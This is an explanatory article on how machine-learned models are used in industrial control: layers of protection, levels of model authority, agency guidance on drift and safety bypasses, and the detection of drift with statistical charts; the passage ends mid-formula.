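# Model drift and safety bypasses when AI is used in industrial control

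## What do learned models do in an industrial plant, and what protects the plant when they are wrong?

Model drift and safety bypasses are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) can make an industrial plant more dangerous. Factories, refineries, power stations and water works use machine-learned models, which are mathematical descriptions fitted to recorded data, to estimate conditions inside equipment, predict breakdowns and sometimes adjust the process. Drift is a growing mismatch between a fixed model and the plant it describes. A bypass is any action or arrangement that stops a safety function from acting when it should. Instruments went out of calibration and people switched off inconvenient safeguards long before machine learning, so engineers surround a hazardous process with several layers of protection and assume that each will sometimes fail. The harm a wrong model can do depends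 largely on where it sits among those layers and what it is allowed to change.

### The control loop

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as valves, pumps and turbines. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. In this loop, a sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value for that property, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or motor. The actuator changes the process, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

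A distillation column makes a good picture. It is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. A heater called the reboiler boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and the lighter components leave at the top. To hold the pressure steady, a transmitter reads it, and a controller opens the valve on the top outlet when the reading is above the setpoint and closes it when the reading is below. Most such controllers are of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) type. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller computes

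output = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

where an engineer tunes the three constants to suit the equipment. The formula contains no description of the column itself.

Loops can also be stacked, so that one loop's output becomes the setpoint of the loop below. In a refinery or chemical works, a distributed control system (DCS) does this across the site. A supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers, and each local controller operates its own valves. A learned model can therefore steer a plant by changing the setpoints of conventional loops, without operating any valves directly.

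### The layers of protection

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates control within normal operating limits from control within safe operating limits. The basic process control system, the ordinary loops that run the plant from day to day, handles control within the normal limits. Companies install it mainly for economic reasons, and HSE limits how much credit they can claim for it as a safeguard. For a control system not designed and assessed as safety related, the lowest failure rate a company may claim is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years.

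When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm calls the operator, who has a chance to correct the problem before any automatic system has to act. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* points out that this response is manual and therefore open to human error. HSE's typical figure is that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training, this may fall to one in a hundred.

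The next layer of protection after the operator is the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course for safety engineers, shows one on a distillation column. Three transmitters, separate from the ordinary pressure loop, measure the column's pressure. If any two read too high, the logic closes two shut-off valves on the reboiler's fuel gas, either of which alone would cut off the heat. This kind of automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. An interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard, whether the command comes from an operator or from the control system. According to HSE, an interlock releases by itself once conditions allow, while a trip should normally stay tripped until someone resets it.

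Relief devices are mechanical. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets high enough and releases the contents to a safe place, often a flare. According to HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems*, the valve takes from tenths of a second to more than a second to respond, while a bursting disc gives way in milliseconds but cannot close again. No software error can hold a spring-loaded valve shut. A person can still defeat one by closing the pipe that leads to it, so HSE forbids isolating a relief device from equipment in use. Relief devices also deal only with pressure, so they cannot help when a water works is adding too much of a chemical.

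Safety engineers put numbers on these layers with a simple multiplication. They start from how often something goes wrong and multiply by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when it is needed:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating failure × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

In the Kenexis example, the pressure loop fails about once in ten years and drives the outlet valve towards closed, so the pressure climbs. The relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The example gives the operator no credit. Kenexis's general rules exclude any safeguard that relies on equipment from the failed loop, and they require that a person have about 20 minutes to respond. That leaves 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 ruptures a year, or one in a thousand years. The course's target for an accident that kills one person is one in 100,000 years, so the safety instrumented system has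 to reduce the risk by a factor of 100, which means failing no more than one time in a hundred. Industry standards grade such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and Kenexis credits a SIL 2 function with this factor of 100.

A learned model that helps to run the column affects the first number in this calculation, which is how often something pushes the column towards its limits. If the model is wrong, that happens more often, and so do demands on the later layers. HSE says of control systems in general that their failures should not place demands on the protective system more often than its designers allowed for. As long as nothing in the later layers relies on the model, its errors do not change the other numbers.

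### Why protection stays separate from control

The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a plant used one pressure transmitter for both the ordinary loop and the trip, and the transmitter stuck at a low reading. The controller would close the outlet valve to raise the pressure. The trip logic would receive the same low reading and fail to act as the pressure rose, so the factor of 100 would be lost. HSE therefore asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system, including their sensors, power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and even maintenance staff. Where two programmable systems guard against the same hazard, it recommends different technology, manufacturers or software, because identical systems tend to have the same faults.

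Safety instrumented systems used to be physically separate from the rest of the controls. NIST describes newer "integrated control and safety systems", sometimes a single device from a single vendor, in which the two can communicate. This lets the control system and its operators see what the safety system is doing. The safety functions must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, but closer integration may erode what *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) calls "the fundamental requirement for separation". The 61508 Association, an industry body concerned with functional safety, wrote that guidance to help buyers of integrated systems ask the right questions. On older plants, software on the control network, including any AI, could not reach the trip logic because no cable connected them. Integrated plants rely on configuration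 and access rights to keep it out.

### The kinds of model, and where they run

Five kinds of model matter here. They differ a good deal in what happens when they are wrong.

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure continuously from others that are easy to measure. For example, a laboratory may report the purity of a column's product only every few hours, while temperature and pressure readings arrive every second. A model fitted to past purity results and the matching temperatures and pressures can estimate purity between laboratory results. Some older mechanical instruments also rely on inference. HSE mentions a type of level gauge that measures back pressure and infers the level from it, so it misreads when the liquid's density changes with temperature. HSE cites the gauge as a reason to measure as directly as possible in protective systems, and the same reasoning applies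 to a learned estimate.

Predictive-maintenance models look for signs of coming failure in data such as vibration and temperature. They normally only read data and recommend inspections or replacements. An error wastes parts or leaves a failure undetected.

A model predictive controller uses a process model, which may be learned, to forecast how the plant would respond over the next minutes or hours to possible moves. It picks the sequence of moves that keeps the forecast closest to the setpoints without moving the controls excessively or crossing set limits, applies the first move, takes new measurements, and repeats the calculation. Engineers often call this family of methods advanced process control. The controller applies its limits to predicted values, so the real plant can cross them if the forecast is wrong.

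A reinforcement-learning controller learns its own control rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers usually train it in a simulator to avoid those errors on a live column, so any inaccuracies in the simulator carry over into the rule it learns.

Language-model agents are the newest use of learned models in industrial plants. These programs use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read documents and data, plan, and carry out actions through other software. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same request can produce different answers. This is awkward in a plant where engineers expect to test a function once and rely on it afterwards.

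Control engineers commonly describe a site's computers with the Purdue Model, which arranges them in levels from the equipment up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts established and potential AI applications by these levels. The table below does the same. The guidance does not assign a level to soft sensors, model predictive controllers or reinforcement-learning controllers, so the table puts them at level 2, following common engineering practice.

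| Purdue level | What it contains | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Mainly a source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, operators' screens | Early detection of equipment faults; soft sensors; model predictive and reinforcement-learning controllers |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Predictive maintenance, support for operators' decisions |
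| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often working on exported plant data |

Language models are mostly used in the upper layers of a plant's systems, away from direct control of equipment such as valves. Custom and network design keep them there, but an agent with the right credentials could easily send a setpoint. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology (OT).

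### How much a model may change

An AI component's authority is what it may change in the plant, and this matters more for safety than the type of algorithm. Most arrangements fit one of three levels of authority. At the lowest level, the component only gives advice. It cannot write to the control system, and a person who agrees with a recommendation enters the change by hand. With supervised change, the component prepares the new setpoint or valve position, and the control system applies it once a person approves. With autonomous change within limits, the component writes its outputs directly, without approval for each one, and fixed rules outside the model limit the changes it can make. CISA and its partners distinguish only between passive systems, which recommend, and active systems, which influence control directly. They warn that problems with active systems can escalate before operators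 notice them.

The best-documented example of a plant moving through these steps is a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, run by the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials. Operators there adjusted two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. *"A world's first" is now routine*, published by the plant's automation supplier, Yokogawa, reports that neither the DCS nor advanced process control had been able to do this, largely because of changes in the weather. Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes the next six months, when the controller was still only advising operators, who reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

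The companies then skipped the middle step and closed the loop. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the two valves for 840 hours without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023, after almost a year of further trial. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, with steam consumption about 40% below that of manual control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told Yokogawa's user conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrained it throughout, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and fall back to the ordinary DCS.

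The record is encouraging, but it comes from interested parties. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global report, and the customer said at Yokogawa's own event that the controller had run without model-related problems. Neither company's account gives figures for how often the limits held the controller back over those four years or how often an operator switched it off, so it is unclear how much the plant relied on the surrounding layers of protection. Yokogawa does report that during the 35-day run, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves were good in this case, but an operator at a screen cannot easily tell an unfamiliar good move from the first sign of a fault. This makes human supervision a weaker check on an autonomous controller than it sounds.

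Under HSE's control-systems guidance, a company that uses an expert system or a "learning system" for direct process control should treat the application as novel and assess its risks accordingly. The guidance relies on references from the 1980s and 1990s, so this advice is much older than the current generation of models.

### Where the pairing of drift and bypass comes from

Model drift and safety bypasses appear side by side in the guidance of 3 December 2025. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it: CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI from the United States, and the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. None of the nine agencies is a process-safety regulator. BP and several network and security companies contributed. The NSA released the guidance as a "cybersecurity information sheet"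 (NSA, 2025).

The guidance is written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents. Its definition of AI is broader and includes conventional rule-based automation and even some safety instrumented systems. By its own account, the guidance may also apply to these. "Safety" in the document always means functional safety, which depends on protective equipment working correctly.

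In the introduction, the agencies give "OT process models drifting over time or safety-process bypasses" as examples of the significant risks that AI brings to OT. They neither define "safety-process bypasses" nor use the phrase again. The closest they come to a definition is in a table of ten AI risks, where the cybersecurity entry covers the manipulation of AI data, models or software to get round functional safety measures. That entry describes an attacker, and leaves out a model that weakens a safeguard through ordinary error and an engineer who relaxes a trip because the AI seems to be doing well. The agencies' background in security may explain the emphasis. Elsewhere they use "bypass" in nearly the opposite sense, telling operators to plan how to bypass a failed AI system.

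According to its disclaimer, the guidance creates no policy and imposes no requirements. The agencies report no incident or measurement for either risk. Their one extended example is a fictional company considering a predictive-maintenance system for a generator, and the danger they describe is that the company replaces equipment too early.

Drift has its own row in the risk table. The agencies write that a model may become less accurate over time as it receives data that its training data did not represent, and that changes to the production process can affect its performance. They list lost productivity, reduced availability and reduced safety among the consequences. The row combines two separate problems. The plant can move into conditions absent from the training data, or the plant itself can change so that relations the model learned correctly no longer hold.

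## What does it mean for a process model to drift, and what causes it?

The agencies' risk table combines two problems under drift, and they call for different remedies. Input shift occurs when the plant moves into conditions unfamiliar to the model. The old records are still accurate, so the model only needs additional records from the new conditions. Concept drift is a change in the relationship the model learned. Some of the old records no longer describe how the plant behaves, and retraining on them can make the model worse.

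### Drift in probabilities

Write x for the inputs the model receives, such as temperatures and flows, and y for the quantity it predicts. P(x) is the distribution of the inputs, meaning how often each combination of readings occurs. P(y | x) is the distribution of y when the inputs are x. Together they make up the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as any change in P(x, y) between two times. Because P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x), at least one of P(x) and P(y | x) must then have changed. A change in P(x) alone is input shift, and any change in P(y | x) is concept drift, whether or not P(x) has also changed.

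Terms for drift are used inconsistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the competing names. Input shift alone is also called "virtual drift", "sampling shift" and "feature change", among other names. Some writers use "concept drift" for a change in P(y | x), others for any change in P(x, y). A plant whose supplier promises to detect concept drift should therefore ask which definition the supplier is using.

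Input shift would not harm a model that was accurate under all conditions. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a case study in 3D printing, points out that real models learn from a limited range of operation and may lose accuracy outside it.

How much accuracy they lose depends on the direction in which the inputs move. Suppose a model's output rises by half a unit for each degree of temperature, and the temperature creeps up by two degrees a month. The output then moves by one unit a month. If the output hardly depends on temperature, the same creep barely changes it. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, turns this into a bound for a model that nobody updates:

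variance of r over the deployment ≤ (β²T/π²) × ∫ E‖J(X)·Ẋ‖² dt

Here r is the model's expected error at a given moment and T is the length of the deployment. Ẋ is the speed and direction of the inputs' movement, J is the slope of the model's output, and β limits how fast the error can change as the output changes. The error can vary a lot only if the inputs move and the model's output changes steeply in the direction they move.

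A model whose output stays flat along a path is safe only if the true answer stays flat too. Otherwise, the model becomes wrong even though its output hasn't changed. Landers simulated this case, and the bound failed in all 400 runs in which the true relation varied with the inputs. The bound held again once the formula included a term for that variation.

### A fouled heat exchanger

A heat exchanger passes heat from a hot stream to a cold one through metal walls. The heat flow is

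Q = UA × ΔT

where U measures how readily heat crosses each square metre of wall, A is the area and ΔT is the average temperature difference between the streams. Take an invented exchanger with UA = 50 kW/K. Transferring 1,000 kW requires a difference of 20 K. Engineers train a model on a year of records to predict the difference each heat load will need, and for 1,000 kW it correctly gives 20 K.

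Deposits then build up on the walls, which engineers call fouling, and UA falls to 40. Transferring the same 1,000 kW now takes a temperature difference of 25 K. The model still predicts 20 K, so the residual, the gap between prediction and measurement, is 5 K. If someone uses the model to set the hot-side temperature, the exchanger delivers 40 × 20 = 800 kW, a fifth less than the process needs. The loads have not changed, so P(x) is the same as before. But P(y | x) has changed, which is called concept drift, because the difference required at 1,000 kW used to cluster around 20 K and now clusters around 25 K.

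Now suppose that the exchanger is still clean but the plant raises the load to 1,500 kW, above the 1,000 kW maximum in the training records. The correct difference is 30 K, assuming that UA stays at 50 (in a real exchanger it varies with the flow). A model that learned the formula Q/50 will predict this correctly. A decision-tree model predicts averages of its training records, none of which are above 20 K, so it still predicts about 20 K. The error is 10 K, twice as large as the one from fouling, although the exchanger itself has not changed.

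Whether a change counts as a shift in P(x) or in P(y | x) also depends on which inputs the model has. The arrival of winter is a change in P(x) for a model with an outdoor-temperature input, but it can change P(y | x) for a model without one.

The two kinds of drift can look alike from a control room. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, simulated a district heating network whose controller used a neural network to predict the effects of its actions. In one run, the water left the heating station 1 °C cooler than the controller's setpoint, as could happen if the model left out some heat losses. In two other runs, customers' heat demand moved to levels absent from the training data, slightly in one and much further in the other. All three changes pushed the controller's performance outside the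 range that the researchers had accepted as normal. Only the larger change in demand forced them to refit the neural network, so the need to refit depended more on the size of the mismatch than on its kind.

### How drift unfolds over time

Drift also varies in its timing. The table follows the definitions in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), with examples from process plants.

| Pattern | What happens | Examples |
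|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new relation replaces the old one at once | A refinery switches to a different crude oil; a crew cleans a fouled exchanger |
| Incremental | The relation changes smoothly, a little at a time | Fouling; an ageing catalyst; a thermometer that reads slightly higher every month |
| Gradual | Old and new relations coexist until the new one takes over | A plant phases in a new feedstock, running some batches on each |
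| Recurring | An earlier relation comes back | Cooling water warms each summer; a plant returns to a product it made last spring |

Many engineers use "gradual" more loosely. *Continual Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2023), for instance, applies it to any slow change, including the ageing of machine parts.

Maintenance can cause drift as well as correct it. Suppose engineers had refitted the exchanger model after the fouling, so that it correctly gave 25 K. When a crew cleans the exchanger, UA returns to 50 overnight and the refitted model's prediction is 5 K too high.

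Input shift and concept drift often occur together. As a catalyst ages, a reactor converts less of its feed at a given temperature, which changes P(y | x). Operators usually raise the temperature to compensate, possibly beyond the range the training data covers.

A model can also become less accurate without any change to the plant's equipment. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) describes a controller commissioned to maximize output when a plant could sell everything it made. When demand falls, the goal becomes minimizing cost, and the plant runs at lower rates and against different limits, where its dynamics may differ from those in the model. The article also names heat exchanger fouling as a simple cause of model degradation. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) lists similar causes: feedstock, operating conditions, and the wear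 of instruments and equipment.

Incremental drift is the hardest kind to notice. The exchanger looks much the same from one day to the next, and PTQ (2026), a refining trade magazine, notes that deviations building up in small steps can pass for normal variability.

### Problems that resemble drift

A large residual is not proof of drift. The date on which the errors began is often the best clue to their cause.

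A poorly fitted model is wrong from the start. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), plants typically sample a quality variable once per eight-hour shift or once a day. A soft sensor trained on three months of daily samples has only about 90 measured values to learn from, which may be too few to capture how the quality variable relates to the sensor's inputs. Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025), in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, warn that neural networks trained on limited data may give unreliable predictions in new or varying conditions. Engineers can check for a poor fit by testing the model on records from the same period that they did not use for training. If it predicts those badly, a change in the plant is not needed to explain the errors.

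Sensor decay is a form of drift because it changes the relation between the reading and the true value. Sensor failure is a different problem, in which the reading may stick at one value or drop to zero, and comparison with a second instrument on the same pipe will usually reveal it. Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, separate the two by assuming that every sensor in their study works correctly, however much its response has aged. In a plant the distinction is less clear, because the maintenance department decides how much error from slow decay counts as failure.

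When a real process fault occurs, such as a leaking exchanger tube, the model may still describe the healthy plant accurately. The residual is then an early sign of the leak, and refitting the model to the new data would remove the warning. Fouling falls between drift and a fault, because a 5 K residual is an error for a controller that relies on the model and also a sign to the maintenance crew that the exchanger needs cleaning.

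Speed of onset is a rough guide to telling these cases apart. *BALLAST* (2026), a proposed defence against attacks on industrial control systems, treats slow mismatch as a maintenance condition and only an abrupt onset as a possible attack. But a harmless change of feedstock can also cause an abrupt mismatch, and a patient attacker could imitate wear. In simulation, BALLAST's plant model needed retraining once the mismatch passed about 15%. That mismatch was produced by altering the model rather than the simulated plant, so the simulation did not test how BALLAST's check for manipulated sensor data would behave as equipment wore out.

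A supplier may also replace the model without telling the plant. Drift concerns a fixed model, so a replacement is not drift, but it is easy to mistake for sudden drift when the model runs on the supplier's own servers, because the outputs change from one day to the next. The plant can detect a replacement by recording inputs with the model's original answers and periodically running those inputs through the model again. If the answers differ, the model has changed. With a language model whose answers vary at random, engineers have to compare many runs.

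### What a controller does to its own data

A model that only gives advice has little effect on the plant, but when a controller acts on the process, its actions also affect the data engineers use to evaluate and refit the model.

Feedback can hide drift from anyone who watches only the controlled variable. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that holds the cold stream's outlet temperature at its setpoint. As fouling lowers the heat transfer coefficient, U, the outlet begins to cool, and the controller compensates by raising the hot stream's inlet temperature. The operator sees an almost level outlet temperature, while the evidence of fouling is in the hot stream's inlet temperature, which rises toward any limit it has.

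In the records from such a loop, the hot inlet temperature climbs for months while the cold outlet temperature barely moves. A model trained only on those two columns would learn that the hot inlet has almost no effect on the outlet, even though the controller holds the outlet steady by adjusting the hot inlet temperature. The pattern in the data depends on both the exchanger and the controller, so retuning or replacing the controller can cause concept drift even if the equipment stays the same.

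Anantharaman and colleagues give an algebraic example of this entanglement. Let A be the strength of the process's response and K the strength of the controller's. The loop's behaviour depends only on the product K × A, so a process of strength 3 with a controller of strength 2 produces the same records as a process of strength 2 with a controller of strength 3. Engineers who do not know K cannot recover A from those records. For the exchanger, the researchers show that engineers cannot recover the complete model from closed-loop records if nobody deliberately varies the setpoint or the incoming temperature. They can still recover U if they already know the rest of the physics. The proof covers only a simple proportional controller, and the tests used simulated data.

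Steady operation makes refitting even harder. Suppose the fouled exchanger runs at 1,000 kW all week and the measured temperature difference, ΔT, stays at 25 K. UA may have fallen to 40, so that ΔT = Q/40. Or UA may still be 50 and a thermometer may have started to read 5 K too high, so that the measured ΔT = Q/50 + 5. Both explanations fit the week's data, and more data at 1,000 kW would not distinguish them. Data at 1,500 kW would, because the measured ΔT would be 37.5 K if UA had fallen and 35 K if the thermometer were wrong.

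Chen and colleagues likewise note that a mismatch in live models generally may come from a wrong parameter, missing physics or too little training, and that operating data alone may not show which. New data also test the model only within the narrow range where the plant is running. Finding the cause usually means deliberately changing the plant's operating conditions, which production managers dislike. Mallick and colleagues note that gathering data with enough variation may even require pausing operation.

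An optimiser adds its own bias by favouring options whose performance the model overestimates. Suppose it must send a 900 kW load through one of two heat exchangers, and lower temperatures save fuel. The model was fitted when both were clean, with UA values of 50 kW/K for the first and 45 kW/K for the second. The first has since fouled to 40 kW/K. The optimiser predicts that the exchangers need temperature differences of 18 K and 20 K, so it picks the first. That exchanger actually needs 22.5 K, whereas the second would have needed 20 K.

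A correctly working optimiser ranks options by their predicted results, so an option moves up the ranking when the model's error makes it look better than it is. This occurs even when the model's errors average out to zero, and decision analysts call it the optimiser's curse. Drift adds new errors, and a controller that compares thousands of possible moves is more likely than a person comparing two to choose one with a large error. This matters most near a plant's constraints, where an optimistic forecast leaves little room for error. According to Oil & Gas Journal, model predictive controllers make money by holding a plant at those constraints. The argument is arithmetical, though, and doesn't show how large the effect is in a working plant.

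### How unmaintained controllers declined

Model predictive control has the longest industrial record, because refineries and chemical plants had installed thousands of these controllers by the early 2000s. Most of their models were simple fits to plant test data rather than neural networks, so their record isn't a forecast of how newer systems will perform.

According to the 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal, such controllers were commonly delivering only half their original value within three years. The article divided installations into four groups. A quarter failed within months of commissioning. Another 40%, with inadequate support and no monitoring, failed within about three years. A further 25% had good support but no monitoring, and continued to deliver reduced benefits. The remaining 10% had both good support and monitoring, and their benefits grew.

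These are practitioners' estimates, and the article does not explain how they were made. Its second part was to present a case study of one monitoring product. The article also cites surveys that found controllers running 86% of the time at Shell and 77% of the time in ethylene plants. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 65% of installations failing, unless the surveys left out controllers that plants had abandoned.

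The 65% figure reappears in *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Control Global, 2020), by Stephen Mayo, Russell Rhinehart and Sundararajan Madihally. The article reports that plants that do not regularly maintain their models turn off about 65% of projects in the second and third years, and that performance declines very little at first and then substantially. It cites the 2006 article, a 2008 consultancy report and a private communication for the figure. The number is probably the sum of the first two groups in the 2006 article, 25% and 40%, although that article said the 25% failed within months of commissioning. Mayo's *APC maintenance scheduling* (2020) cites several articles reporting that after 18 to 24 months more than half of installations had been removed or performed no better than the plant had before. Mayo considers the process drifting away from the model a primary reason.

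Controllers also lose performance for reasons other than drift. In their 2013 paper *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira drew on experience with 11 polymer production lines at seven sites of the petrochemical company Braskem. They agree that controllers lose value without maintenance. The causes they list include inadequate models and new product recipes, but also faulty instruments, poor tuning, network failures and staff changes. Some operators did not trust the controller, or would not turn it back on because they did not know why a colleague had turned it off. The paper does not estimate how much each cause contributed. The industrial record therefore supports the claim that neglected controllers often fall out of use within a few years, but we cannot tell from it how fast their models drifted.

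In 2026, Mallick and colleagues came closer to isolating the model's effect because their simulation had no operators or staff changes that could also influence the results. However, they chose the size of each disturbance themselves, so their results show that a mismatch can degrade a controller but not how often it does.

### Thirty-six months of gas sensors

Laboratory recordings give a cleaner measurement of drift. Between January 2007 and February 2011, a laboratory at the University of California San Diego exposed the same 16 metal-oxide gas sensors to six known gases. In the laboratory's records, this period is numbered as 36 months. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, by Alexander Vergara and colleagues, introduced the data and describes the conditions as tightly controlled. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012)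 contains 13,910 measurements in ten batches, ordered by time. The task is to identify the gas from the sensors' response.

When a conventional classifier was cross-validated within any one of the first nine batches (trained on part of the batch and tested on the rest), it named the gas correctly at least 98.9% of the time. Accuracy across batches was much lower. In 2013, Liu and Tang trained a range of methods on the earlier batches and tested them on the later ones. Every method became less accurate over time, including their own, which they had designed to slow the decline.

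In 2026 Landers trained a standard neural network on the first two batches, used the next three to choose its settings, and then froze it. On the last five batches, from months 17 to 36, its average accuracy across five gases was 57.6%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 68% when Landers trained the network to be less sensitive in the directions in which the sensors had already begun to drift. Drift may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because the mix of gas concentrations also varied between batches.

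Broader training data helped more. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports accuracy of 85 to 89% on the same recordings after training on nine batches and testing on the remaining one. This task is easier than prediction in a working plant, because when the test batch comes from the middle of the period, the training data include later recordings, which a soft sensor in service would not have.

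A test can also hide drift. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) examined a different set of recordings by Vergara and colleagues, made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, and the sensors' resting signal jumped between sessions, so that signal often identified the gas before any had reached the sensors. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the session rather than the gas. Engineers who shuffle plant records before dividing them into training and test sets risk the same mistake, because neighbouring records share the same fouling and sensor errors.

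Newer algorithms have not removed the problem. *LDAC-Net* (2026) tested models on a 2025 benchmark with 62 sensor channels and strong drift over twelve months. Four ordinary models working from raw signals identified 43% to 59% of samples correctly, and a network designed to cope with drift identified about 71%.

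## How can drift be noticed before it does harm?

The researchers who recorded the gas sensors could measure drift because they knew which gas was in the chamber at every reading. Plant engineers rarely know the correct value when a model makes its prediction, so they either compare the prediction with a later measurement or watch the model's inputs for signs that conditions in the plant have changed. Monitoring inputs works immediately, but it gives only indirect evidence about the predictions, which the later measurement tests directly.

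### Comparing predictions with measurements

The oldest tool is the Shewhart control chart, which quality engineers have used since the 1920s. An engineer plots each residual as it arrives and investigates any that falls more than three standard deviations from the normal average. The chart detects a large jump almost at once but is slow to detect small shifts, such as early fouling or sensor decay, because most residuals stay inside the limits.

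A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small discrepancies until they become conspicuous:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t)/s − k)

Here e(t) is the latest residual minus its normal average, s is the residual's normal standard deviation, and k is an allowance subtracted at every step. The max keeps the sum from falling below zero. A second sum uses −e(t) to catch a shift in the other direction, and the chart gives an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h.

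A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. While the model has not drifted, e(t)/s averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. If the average residual shifts by one standard deviation, the sum gains about half a unit per sample and passes 5 after about ten samples. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives exact averages of 10.38 samples to detect the shift and 465.44 samples before a false alarm. The table converts the chapter's figures into days for a soft sensor that engineers check against laboratory samples.

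| Shift in the average residual | CUSUM, samples to alarm | One sample a day | Three samples a day | Shewhart chart, samples to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 465 days | 155 days | 370 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 38 days | 13 days | 155 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10.4 | 10 days | 3.5 days | 44 |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.0 | 4 days | 1.3 days | 6.3 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.6 days | 0.9 days | 2.0 |

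The Shewhart chart is faster than the CUSUM chart only for the largest shift, so plants often run both, according to the chapter. In its example of 15 simulated readings, the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading falls outside the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM chart gives its alarm at the twelfth, five readings after the change.

A false alarm every 465 days sounds tolerable for one model, but a site with 50 soft sensors, each checked once a day, would have one about every nine days. With three checks a day, it would have one about every three days. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but increases every other figure in the table.

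These averages apply when the residuals are independent and normally distributed, engineers know their normal average and spread, and the shift is sudden. Fouling, however, builds up gradually. Suppose the average residual grows by a twentieth of a standard deviation per day, with one sample a day. Ignoring random scatter, the sum stays at zero for ten days because the residual does not exceed the allowance. It passes 5 on day 24, when the residual has reached 1.2 standard deviations.

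Machine-learning researchers more often use the Page-Hinkley test. It keeps a running total

m(t) = sum of (x(i) − μ₀ − K) for i = 1 to t

and gives an alarm when m(t) exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than H. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that this is mathematically the same as one side of a CUSUM chart. The difference in practice is in μ₀, the reference average. Quality engineers fix it in advance, from a target or a period of known good operation. In the drift literature, μ₀ is most often the average of all observations so far, including the current one.

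A moving reference is risky when drift is slow, because the reference shifts with the drift. In the example above, if the averaging began on the same day as the drift, the alarm would come on day 41 instead of day 24, when the residual would be about two standard deviations. A long record of good operation before the drift would reduce this effect. A plant that buys a Page-Hinkley monitor should still ask how the monitor sets μ₀.

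The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is for models whose answers are either right or wrong, such as a classifier that labels a bearing healthy or faulty. After t predictions with an error rate p, the standard deviation of that rate is

s = √(p(1 − p)/t)

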